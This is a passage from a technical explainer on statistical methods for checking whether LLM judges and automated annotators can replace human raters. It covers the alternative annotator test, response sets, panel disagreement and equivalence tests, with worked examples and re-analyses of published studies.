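The forced choices are identical, but a platform that removes comments when at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label would keep the first comment and remove the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the task gives people an option for every combination of labels, such as a "maybe" that they must choose when both labels are reasonable.

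When more than one label is reasonable, models and people may choose differently, which matters for choosing a judge. A model that agrees with people on which labels are reasonable, but leans towards "toxic" when forced to pick one, will look inaccurate. Another model can match people's forced choices for the wrong reasons.

The researchers tested nine commercial models on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They used various measures to select the best judge, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected on response sets.

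In the toxicity results from an earlier version of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models on forced choices. However, its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh on forced choices but was the best judge on response sets.

These figures depend on an assumption about people. The researchers asked the models for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item, but the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so they simulated the human response sets. The key quantity was the chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, which they varied over the range they had measured in the models. For the fluency of summaries, this chance was between 0.10 and 0.53 depending on the model. The results show how badly forced choices can mislead if people vary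 as much as models do, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

The size of the problem also depended on the measure. When the chance was below about 0.2 to 0.3, judges selected with one measure that compares the full distribution of forced choices were almost as good as those selected on response sets. Accuracy and kappa, which use only the most common choice, did worse even when the chance was low.

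The easiest remedy is to write guidelines that tell people what to do when two labels fit. For existing datasets, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking annotators to give both a single label and a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable, for a small subset of items. In their simulations, a subset of 100 items was enough to select judges nearly as good as those selected using response sets for every item.

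Scoring against one person at a time doesn't solve this problem. It keeps the differences between people but still records only one label from each.

### One judge and two panels

The discussion so far has taken the choice of human annotators for granted. SummEval is unusual because a panel of three experts and a separate panel of five crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, rated the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. Narayanan had one language model, Qwen2.5-32B, score all the summaries and calculated the correlation between its scores and each panel's average ratings.

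| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge would look fairly good in a study that used only the experts and useless in one that used only the crowdworkers. The experts predict the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge does, so the difference isn't due to a weakness in the judge. A stronger judge wouldn't agree more with the crowdworkers either. Across six models from the same family, with the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

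Correcting for noise doesn't reveal the problem. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The square roots of these values, 0.89 and 0.91, are the ceilings on the judge's correlations. Dividing by the ceilings raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. Noise alone could reduce a correlation of 0.64 to 0.03 only if the reliability of the crowdworkers' average were about 0.002.

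Reliability measures whether the members of a panel agree with each other. The crowdworkers did agree, but apparently about something other than what the experts were rating. Narayanan analysed ratings of summaries that 16 summarisation systems had each written of the same 100 articles. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than expected by chance. Differences between articles explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. A developer who wanted to know which system writes the best summaries could learn almost nothing from the crowdworkers' ratings, however many crowdworkers took part.

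This check is easy to run on any panel that has rated several systems. It can show that a panel's ratings don't distinguish between the systems, but a panel that passes may still be rating the wrong thing.

The cause of the difference is unknown. Narayanan found that neither the length of the summaries nor a tendency to give a summary similar ratings on all four qualities could explain it. Both panels followed the same written instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which raised their agreement and therefore their measured reliability. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing other people's scores. A data error could also produce this pattern: if the crowdworkers' ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the ratings would still agree with each other and vary by article, but would not vary by system.

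The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt, so a gap this large may be rare. It shows that the two panels aren't interchangeable, but not that the experts were right. Few other datasets allow the same test, because it requires separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups, and most datasets publish a single combined score.

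## Advantage probability and the alternative annotator test

Besides the missing pass mark, Calderon and colleagues see three problems with the usual measures. Researchers mostly calculate accuracy, F1 and correlation against a majority vote, which hides how much the annotators disagreed. Kappa-type coefficients describe how well a group agrees internally, while the company wants to compare one new annotator with the group. Finally, all these measures can show at most that a model matches people, not that it is the better choice.

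Ordinary accuracy can show whether an automated annotator does better than a human, provided the human's accuracy is measured too. If the automated annotator agrees with the other annotators on 90% of items and a typical human agrees with them on 85%, the automated annotator is ahead. Comparisons usually leave out the human figure. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, calculates it for each human annotator and adds a rule for deciding whether the automated annotator can replace them.

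### How the test works

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test then has six steps:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, score how well the model's label fits the labels of the remaining people, and score the left-out person's label in the same way. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is minus the root mean squared difference, so higher is better. For free text, it is the average similarity to the other texts.
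3. Calculate ρ_model, the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the person, and ρ_person, the share on which the person scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether ρ_model is greater than ρ_person − ε. The cost allowance ε gives the model a head start because it is cheaper than a person.
5. Repeat this for each person and correct for running several tests.
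6. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of people the model beat. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

The test in step 4 is a t-test. Let d be 1 on items where the person did better, −1 where the model did better and 0 for ties. With d̄ as the mean of d, s as its standard deviation and n as the number of items,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t counts as a win for the model. The correction in step 5, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at 5% or less, even when the tests depend on each other. With three human annotators, the model beats all three if the largest p-value is at most 0.027. Otherwise, it beats two if the second smallest is at most 0.018, or one if the smallest is at most 0.009.

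The advantage probability, ρ, is the average of ρ_model over all the human annotators. It is unrelated to Spearman's rho. Calderon and colleagues prove that a program reaches the maximum ρ of 1 if it always gives the panel's majority label or, for numerical ratings, the panel's mean. "Better than a person" therefore means closer to the panel, so a program loses the comparison on any item where it is right and the whole panel is wrong.

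If correct answers exist, as in an exam, researchers can score the model and the human annotators against those answers and set ε to 0. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 when three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but its winning rate can be at most 1/3.

### Ten datasets and six models

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. They left Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B out of two datasets because those models couldn't process images. The results below are for prompts without examples.

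| Dataset and task | People | ε | Models that passed | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| LGBTeen: quality of support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench: better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Framing: yes/no questions on climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
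| CEBaB-A: opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions | 6 trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| KiloGram: describing abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 | 0.61 |

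Models passed in 25 of 56 cases, and results varied within a dataset. On the skin lesions, all four models passed when they counted colours or looked for a bluish glow, but failed on asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that needs several kinds of label should therefore test each kind separately.

Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped nearly all the models, and two models then passed on SummEval. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. Today's models are much stronger, so the pass rates are out of date, but how the measures behaved is still informative.

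### What the advantage probability adds

Ranking models by ρ gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. On categorical tasks, Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.92. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings differed on fewer than one pair per dataset on average. On the other tasks, excluding SummEval, tau between the rankings by ρ and by the traditional measure averaged 0.84.

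Calderon and colleagues see this as support for ρ. They also prefer it because it is easy to interpret and works for any type of label. It is also finer-grained than the winning rate, which can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with three human annotators.

Values of ρ are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how often the model and the human annotator tie. With the same ε of 0.1, Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the test on KiloGram with a ρ of 0.61, while Mistral failed on CEBaB-A with a ρ of 0.81. Two free-text descriptions almost never have exactly the same similarity to the others, so ties are rare on KiloGram and a model as good as a person would get about 0.5. CEBaB-A has only three categories, so ties are common and such a model would score far higher.

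A ρ of 0.8 can thus be good or bad, depending on the matching ρ_person. The share of ties is ρ_model + ρ_person − 1. Studies should report wins, ties and losses, since a reader who sees only ρ can't tell a model that often beats people from one that usually gives the same answer as they do.

### What ties do

Ties matter most in a common design where three people give yes/no labels. When one person is left out, two remain. The table shows every case in which at least one of these two says "yes". The cases in which both say "no" mirror the first four rows.

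| Remaining two | Left-out person | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes, yes | Yes | No | Model loses |
| Yes, yes | No | Yes | Model wins |
| Yes, yes | No | No | Tie |
| Yes, no | Either | Either | Tie |

The model loses only where it contradicts all three people. This gives

ρ = 1 − share of items on which the model contradicts a unanimous panel

If the panel is unanimous on 80% of items, a model that chooses between two labels at random contradicts the panel on 40% of all items and gets a ρ of 0.60. Random labels therefore count as "as good as or better than" a person's on most items.

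A model that is as good as a person scores much higher. Suppose three people and a model are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The people are unanimous on 73% of items, and the model contradicts their unanimous answer on 7.4% of all items, so its ρ is 0.93. Labelling by coin flip would score 0.64 against the same people.

In this design, ρ_person − ρ_model equals the person's average raw agreement with the other two people minus the model's. The alt-test therefore compares the model's accuracy with that of one person at a time, with an allowance. It shares accuracy's weakness when one label is rare.

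### A useless annotator that passes

Suppose three employees check 100 responses for violations, and we apply the test to an annotator that always answers "no". The last three columns compare this annotator with any one of the employees.

| Employees' labels | Items | It wins | Ties | It loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "yes" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All "no" | 86 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| One "yes", two "no" (each employee is alone on two) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
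| One "no", two "yes" (each employee is alone on one) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 2 | 93 | 5 |

The annotator wins the two items on which the left-out employee was alone in saying "yes". The result is the same for each employee:

1. ρ_model is (2 + 93)/100 = 0.95, and ρ_person is (5 + 93)/100 = 0.98.
2. The mean of d is 0.03. Its standard deviation is √[(7 − 100 × 0.03²)/99] = 0.264.
3. With an ε of 0.1, t = (0.03 − 0.1) / (0.264/10) = −2.65.
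4. The one-sided p-value is about 0.005, well below 0.027, so the annotator beats all three employees. Its winning rate is 1.

The annotator passes with a ρ of 0.95 although it finds no violations. Against the majority vote, its kappa and F1 are both 0. Disagreement within the panel doesn't explain this result, since the panel's Fleiss' kappa is 0.63. When two employees see a violation, the third also sees it in five cases out of six.

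More items would only make the result look more certain, because the expected difference of 0.03 stays below the allowance ε of 0.1. With enough items, an annotator that always says "no" passes whenever the share of unanimous violations is below ε. Violations made up 8.3% of the company's 1,000 responses, so unanimous violations made up at most 8.3%. For experts, Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2, which would let this annotator pass even when violations are more common.

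### Reweighting for rare labels

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose weighting each item by how rare its label is:

weight = number of items / number of items with the same majority label

The method leaves out one annotator and takes the majority label from the rest, so the excluded annotator can't influence it. It then weights the items so that each label has the same total weight. In the t-test, it replaces n with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

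With three employees, only two remain when one is left out. In the example, both say "yes" on 6 items and "no" on 88, and they disagree on the other 6. The formula doesn't specify how to count items on which they disagree. The next table compares three rules, again with an ε of 0.1.

| Split pairs count as | Weight of a "yes" item | Always "no": ρ | Always "no": ρ_person − ρ | Effective sample size |
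|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 16.7 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 23 |
| Half "yes", half "no" | 11.1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 33 |
| "Yes" | 8.3 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 42 |

The reweighting repairs this result. Under every rule, the difference exceeds the allowance of 0.1, so the annotator that always says "no" beats nobody.

Weighting fixes this problem, but it also lets a few items decide the outcome. A model that misses one of the five unanimous violations and otherwise matches the majority finds seven of the eight violations with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.93. Without weights, its t is −6 and it passes easily. With weights, it needs a t of about −1.95 or lower to pass. Its t is −1.25 if split pairs count as "no", −1.82 if they count half and half, and −2.35 if they count as "yes", so it passes only in the last case.

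A team that uses the reweighting should therefore choose its rule for split pairs in advance and label many more violations than a random sample of 100 contains. It should also report that each employee recognises five of the six items that both colleagues call violations, while the annotator that always says "no" recognises none.

Another remedy is to correct for chance agreement. Omar and colleagues, including the three researchers who introduced the alt-test, later built a successor that measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes when a model's label replaces one human label per item. In this example, alpha would fall from 0.63 to about 0.29, while the successor's standard margin would allow a drop of only about 0.04.

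### A high score for a common rating: Mistral on SummEval

The same effect appeared in real data. Across the four qualities that SummEval's experts rated, Mistral 7B had the highest ρ of the six models, 0.62, although its correlation with the experts was only 0.12. Most of the effect came from consistency (whether a summary states only what the article supports), for which 89% of the experts' ratings were 5.

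| Model | r, all qualities | ρ, all qualities | r, consistency | ρ, consistency | Share of 5s, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 18% |

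Mistral was the only model to pass on consistency, and it beat all three experts. Calderon and colleagues read this as a strength of their method. Mistral used the scale as the experts did, while the other models gave 4s and 3s to summaries that the experts considered faultless. Correlation can't detect that difference. The average ratings partly support their reading, at about 4.7 for the experts, 4.9 for Mistral and 4.0 for GPT-4o.

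The opposite reading is that Mistral got a higher ρ because it hardly distinguished between summaries. On consistency, ρ follows the share of 5s a model gives almost exactly and has little to do with how well the model separates good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues note that a model that always answered 5 would pass. Its ρ would be at least 0.89, higher than Mistral's, because it can't lose on any item that most of the experts gave a 5.

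The second reading is more convincing for most uses, because people check consistency mainly to find summaries that get something wrong, and Mistral's ratings are nearly useless for that. GPT-4o's harshness is also easier to fix than Mistral's tendency to give almost everything a 5, since adjusting the scale can't separate summaries that have the same rating. Adding four examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's share of 5s on consistency from 31% to 84%. Over all four qualities, its ρ rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and its correlation from 0.49 to 0.60.

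Comparing how often the model and the experts gave each rating, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, would reveal both GPT-4o's harshness and Mistral's uniformity.

### Choosing the cost allowance

The test's result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models. Below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset except CEBaB-S. Above 0.3, the only failures were on SummEval and by Gemini 1.5 Pro on KiloGram. Their rule of thumb is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, but they accept any value that a researcher can justify.

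They give two reasons for a larger allowance with experts: experts cost more, so a model saves more money, and their labels are more reliable. They also list how serious mistakes would be, which often favors a smaller allowance. A hospital pays for specialists because errors are dangerous, and that is a poor reason to tolerate more errors from a model. With an ε of 0.2, a model that does better than an expert on only 10% of items and worse on 25% will still pass if the test includes enough items.

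A win in the alt-test therefore doesn't mean that the model did better than the person. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) used the test to justify an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which rated how well chatbots handled ordinary questions and questions that rest on a false assumption. Three graduate students rated the same responses, and ε was 0.15. The judge won against all three on both kinds of question, and the paper states that it outperformed humans in all cases.

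The published rates are enough to recover the counts and to repeat the test with ε at 0.

| Questions | Student | Judge closer to the others | Tied | Student closer | p-value with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (74) | 1 | 11 | 58 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary (74) | 2 | 12 | 54 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary (74) | 3 | 8 | 58 | 8 | 0.50 |
| False assumption (72) | 1 | 12 | 50 | 10 | 0.34 |
| False assumption (72) | 2 | 43 | 23 | 6 | Below 0.001 |
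| False assumption (72) | 3 | 12 | 54 | 6 | 0.08 |

Without the allowance, the judge beats only the second student, and only on questions with false assumptions. Against the third student on ordinary questions, it was better on eight responses and worse on eight, which the test counts as a win when ε is 0.15. The results support the judge as a reasonable substitute for these students, but apart from that one case, they don't show that it is better.

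Researchers could make the choice of ε less important by reporting the smallest value at which their model passes. In the example with three employees, the annotator that labels every item "no" needs an ε of at least about 0.08 to pass, while an exact copy of the majority vote needs only about 0.003. At an ε of 0.05, only the copy would pass. At an ε of 0, even the copy would fail, because 100 items contain too few disagreements to prove that it is better than a person.

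### Weak and divided panels

A fixed allowance is more generous when people are less accurate. Suppose again that three people give yes/no labels with independent errors. If each person is right with probability a and the model with probability p, the expected difference in the test is

ρ_person − ρ_model = (2a − 1) × (a − p)

The factor a − p is the model's real shortfall in accuracy, and multiplying it by 2a − 1 shrinks it. A shortfall of ten points appears as eight when a is 0.9 and as four when a is 0.7. Given enough items, the model passes if the difference is below ε. The next table shows how accurate the model has to be to pass. Its kappa values assume both labels are equally common.

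| Accuracy of each person | Kappa between two people | Model accuracy needed, ε = 0.1 | Model accuracy needed, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 84% | 73% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 78% | 65% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 63% | 47% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 45% | 20% |

If people are right 80% of the time and ε is 0.2, a model could pass by flipping a coin. If people are right 70% of the time, a model that is wrong far more often than right could pass with the same ε.

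The alternative annotator test gets easier to pass the more the human annotators disagree, as Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) point out in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. They work for Redpine, which sells access to scientific articles, and used LLM judges to decide whether answers to medical questions stated certain required facts. Three experts checked a sample. With an ε of 0.2, two judges each beat all three experts. But the experts' alpha on whether an answer stated a fact was only 0.53, and it ranged from 0.20 to 0.75 between medical fields. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided beforehand to call a judge adequate only if this alpha reached 0.80, so they did not call either judge adequate.

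By the formula above, an alpha of 0.53 corresponds to experts who are right about 86% of the time, and a judge could pass at an ε of 0.2 with an accuracy of about 59%. The other figures in the study are better evidence for the judges. The main judge matched the expert majority on 90% of the facts where a majority of experts agreed. Its average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts.

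Calderon and colleagues expect the test to be harder to pass when the human annotators disagree. If the remaining annotators contradict each other, luck largely determines whether the model or the left-out annotator matches them better. With this added noise, the model may fail for lack of evidence. They consider this useful because a failure can alert researchers to vague guidelines or unsuitable annotators.

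Both descriptions are right, but they apply to different models. When the human annotators disagree with each other, a model as good as they are needs more items to pass. Disagreement helps a worse model because it makes the model's shortfall look smaller, and with enough items the model passes.

A researcher could also recruit poor annotators so that a model beats them. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to describe the annotators, publish the labels and always report how well the annotators agree with each other. If agreement is low, they advise an ε below 0.1 and more items. The formula supports this advice, but following it doesn't remove the problem. With annotators who are right 70% of the time and an ε of 0.05, the model still needs an accuracy of only 58%.

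Calderon and colleagues also found in simulations that, when the human annotators were unreliable, a model passed the test more easily as the number of categories grew. This happened because the model and the left-out person both often chose a label that nobody else had chosen, which counts as a tie. In such cases, they recommend also reporting accuracy against the majority label.

A single weak annotator can also distort the result. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the second student's rating of answers to false assumptions was at least as close to the others' average as the judge's on only 40% of items, compared with 83% for the other two students. Beating this student is weak evidence of the judge's quality, and the student's ratings also made up half of the average used to assess each of the others. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting human annotators by a quality score, for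 instance from a qualification test. Researchers should set these weights before they see the results.

If a team trusts only one expert, the alt-test can compare the model and less qualified annotators against that expert's labels. This shows whether the team should use the model or those annotators for the remaining items, but the result overstates the model's quality if the annotators are poor.

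### Few items per annotator

The alt-test runs a separate comparison for each human annotator, so each one has to label enough items. Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 because the t-test is unreliable with fewer. For smaller samples, they recommend a different test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. When they resampled their datasets with an ε of 0.2, the best model usually needed fewer than 100 items to begin passing, and fewer than 50 in half the datasets. With an ε of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150.

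These figures fit the simple model used above. If the people and the automated annotator are each correct 90% of the time, an 80% chance of the annotator beating a given person takes somewhat more than 100 items when ε is 0.1 and about 30 when ε is 0.2. A team that labels 50 items and chooses a small ε will often reject an automated annotator that is as good as its staff, so failing the test in that case is only weak evidence against the annotator.

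Many studies divide the annotation among a large group of people instead. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 mini could judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. They recruited 288 people online, who each compared 10 pairs from a set of 50. Ten pairs per person are far too few to run a separate test for each annotator, so Bamberger and colleagues left out the winning rate and reported only ρ, which was 0.841. They describe the judge as well aligned with human judgment on this topic.

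The judge's ρ of 0.84 is better than a typical participant's score, but the lead is much smaller than a reader might infer from 0.84 alone. Two participants chose the same argument only 56% of the time. In the other 44% of pairs, one of them sided with the majority and beat the other, so each lost on 22% of pairs on average. A participant in the judge's place would therefore have a ρ of about 0.78, and someone choosing by coin flip would have at least 0.66.

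The judge's lead is also uncertain because there are only 50 pairs. The judge matched the majority on 36 of them (72%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 83%), while a typical participant matched the majority on at most 67%. Finding out whether the judge is reliably better than a participant would require more pairs, because recruiting more people would only establish what the majority thinks of these 50.

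When small panels have labelled separate sets of items, Calderon and colleagues suggest joining one person from each panel into a single "combined annotator" with enough items. They prefer collecting more labels, because combining people with different habits adds noise and makes the model more likely to fail.

The original alt-test formulas allow people to skip items. In WAX, for example, the eight crowdworkers labelled an average of 172 of the 246 items. The formulas do require a record of who gave each label, which many published datasets leave out. Omar and colleagues, however, describe the test as unusable unless the same people label every item, which ruled it out for 11 of their 20 datasets.

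## Other tests that put the automated annotator in a human's place

The alt-test compares a program with one person at a time, item by item. Other tests compare two overall figures, one for how well the program agrees with people and one for how well people agree with each other. If the two are close, the program could take a person's place on the panel. These tests differ in how they measure agreement and how they compare the figures.

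| Test | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Williams' index | Program–human agreement divided by human–human agreement |
| Individual equivalence index | Human–human agreement minus program–human agreement |
| Statistical Turing test | Change in Fleiss' kappa when the program replaces one rater |
| Equivalence test on alpha | Change in Krippendorff's alpha, which must be small in both directions |
| Judge's Verdict | Distance of the program's kappa from the human average, in standard deviations |
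| Rater equivalence | Number of people whose combined label scores as well as the program |

### Williams' index

The oldest of these tests is G. W. Williams's 1976 index, which Vanbelle and Albert describe in *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters*. The index divides the average agreement between one rater and each member of a group by the average agreement between all pairs within the group. A value of 1 means the rater agrees with the group's members as well as they agree with each other.

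Williams' data included 28 blood samples that three reference laboratories and one other laboratory had tested for syphilis. The published figures imply that two reference laboratories agreed 81% of the time and the other laboratory agreed with them 65% of the time, for an index of 0.65/0.81 = 0.81. The other laboratory called 29% of the samples borderline, compared with 11% for the reference laboratories, but the index doesn't show this reason for its lower agreement.

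Vanbelle and Albert's main objection is that the index doesn't correct for chance. The index also doesn't show how high the agreement is. A program that agrees with people 60% of the time scores 1 if people also agree with each other 60% of the time.

Researchers can compute the ratio with other measures, and the result may depend on the measure. Bonmati, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic segmentation method of pelvic floor levator hiatus in ultrasound*, trained a neural network to outline an opening in the pelvic-floor muscles. Three human operators outlined the same 91 images. The index was 1.03 for the overlap between outlines but 0.68 for the largest distance between them. The abstract cites the 1.03 as evidence that the network performs as well as the operators.

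The index of 1.03 is probably inverted. The median overlap was 0.90 between the network and an operator and 0.92 between two operators, so the index should be slightly below 1. The network with the lowest median overlap also had the highest index, 1.085. This would happen if the researchers put overlap scores into a formula meant for distances, where lower is better. The correct index would then be about 0.97.

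### The individual equivalence index

Radiologists often want to replace a standard scan with a quicker one when no surgery or biopsy can show which is right. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, recommend testing whether the two are interchangeable. The test first measures how often two readers agree when both use the standard scan, then how often they agree when one of them uses the new scan. The individual equivalence index is the difference:

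index = agreement (standard, standard) − agreement (standard, new)

Researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. Barnhart and Haber compare the idea to bioequivalence, the standard regulators use to decide whether one drug can substitute for another.

Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, had three radiologists read 50 patients' spine scans with a standard protocol and a shorter one, and set the limit for the index at five percentage points. For arthritis of the small spinal joints, agreement was 73.6% when both radiologists used the standard protocol and 73.7% when one used the shorter one. The 95% interval for the index ran from −1.3 to 1.4 points, well below the limit, and all eight types of finding passed.

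Passing meant very little for one of the eight, spondylolysis, a small fracture in a vertebra. Radiologists agreed on whether it was present at 99.3% of sites, but their kappa of 0.54 implies that they saw it at only about 0.7% of sites. A scan that never showed the fracture would also have agreed with the standard readings about 99.3% of the time, so no realistic error could have exceeded a five-point limit.

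AI developers sometimes report the same two figures without setting a limit on the gap between them. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, includes an automated grader that predicts which of two pieces of work an expert would prefer. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. Whether a five-point gap is small enough depends on the use. This gap couldn't pass a five-point limit like that of Zanchi and colleagues, because the upper end of any confidence interval around it would be above five points.

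### Why finding no difference doesn't show equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two things are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. *Pooling morphometric estimates*, a study of brain measurements, points out that such tests are designed to detect differences, not to prove similarity. If a study finds no significant difference, the two things may be equal, or the study may be too small to detect a difference.

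For example, on the 100-item panel from the previous section, the annotator that always answers "no" agrees with an employee on 91% of items on average, while two employees agree on 94%. The next table gives the 95% interval for this three-point gap and shows what would happen if the company labelled 1,000 items in the same proportions.

| Items | Gap and 95% interval | Ordinary test | Five-point limit |
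|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points (−1.7 to 7.7) | No significant difference | Not shown to be within the limit |
| 1,000 | 3 points (1.5 to 4.5) | Significant difference | Within the limit |

The ordinary test favours the automated annotator when there is little data and rejects it when there is more, so a researcher who wanted it to pass could label fewer items. With a limit on the acceptable gap, the researcher instead needs enough data to rule out a gap above that limit.

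The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a limit of five points, one test checks whether the data rule out that the program's agreement is at least five points below the human figure, and the other checks whether they rule out that it is at least five points above. The program passes if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

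If higher agreement isn't a problem, researchers need only the test for lower agreement. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the alt-test is one too, with ε as its limit.

As in the alt-test, a limit doesn't keep out an annotator that finds no violations once there are enough items.

### The version for measurements

For numerical measurements, researchers use a related figure called the individual equivalence coefficient. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* defines it as

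coefficient = (Q_TR − Q_RR) / (Q_RR / 2)

Q_TR is the average squared difference between the program's measurement and a person's, and Q_RR is the average squared difference between two people's. The coefficient is 0 when the program differs from people as much as they differ from each other, and negative when it differs less.

*Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real-world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) applied it to software that estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The software used images from a handheld scanner, while two people used images from a full-size one. The coefficient was −0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to −0.16, so the software easily met the limit of 0.25.

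But the software found only 61% (interval 42% to 78%) of the patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the main sign of trouble in this study. Half of the patients it flagged were false alarms, so its accuracy of 93% was no higher than that of an annotator that called every heart normal. The coefficient averages over all patients, and most had normal hearts, so errors on the few with weak hearts hardly affect it. It also covers only the 410 of 867 patients for whom the software and both people produced a figure, which probably leaves out many difficult scans.

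The 61% needs a human figure beside it too, since a second person would also have missed some of these patients.

A program could even pass without looking at the scans. If it gave every patient the average value, its coefficient would be s²/e² − 1, where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of each person's errors. This is below 0.25 whenever two people's measurements correlate at less than about 0.56.

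### The statistical Turing test

Another test, the statistical Turing test, replaces one rater on a panel with the program, recalculates the panel's agreement and repeats this for each rater. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, studied it for programs that detect seizures in newborn babies' brain recordings. In the original version, a program passed if the 95% interval for the change in agreement contained zero for at least one replaced rater. This again treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of equivalence, and the program only has to pass against the weakest rater.

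Kljajic and colleagues turned it into a non-inferiority test with four steps:

1. Resample the data many times and calculate the human raters' Fleiss' kappa each time.
2. Set the margin m to the average of these kappas minus their 2.5th percentile.
3. In each resample, replace each rater in turn with the program and average the changes in kappa.
4. Pass the program if the 5th percentile of this average change is above −m.

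The margin depends on the amount of data, because it measures how precisely the study estimates the human kappa. If the study resamples recordings, the margin shrinks as the study grows, so a program could fail in a large study because of a trivial drop in kappa that would pass in a small one. A limit based on how much agreement users can tolerate losing wouldn't change with the size of the study.

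### Which test recognises a good rater

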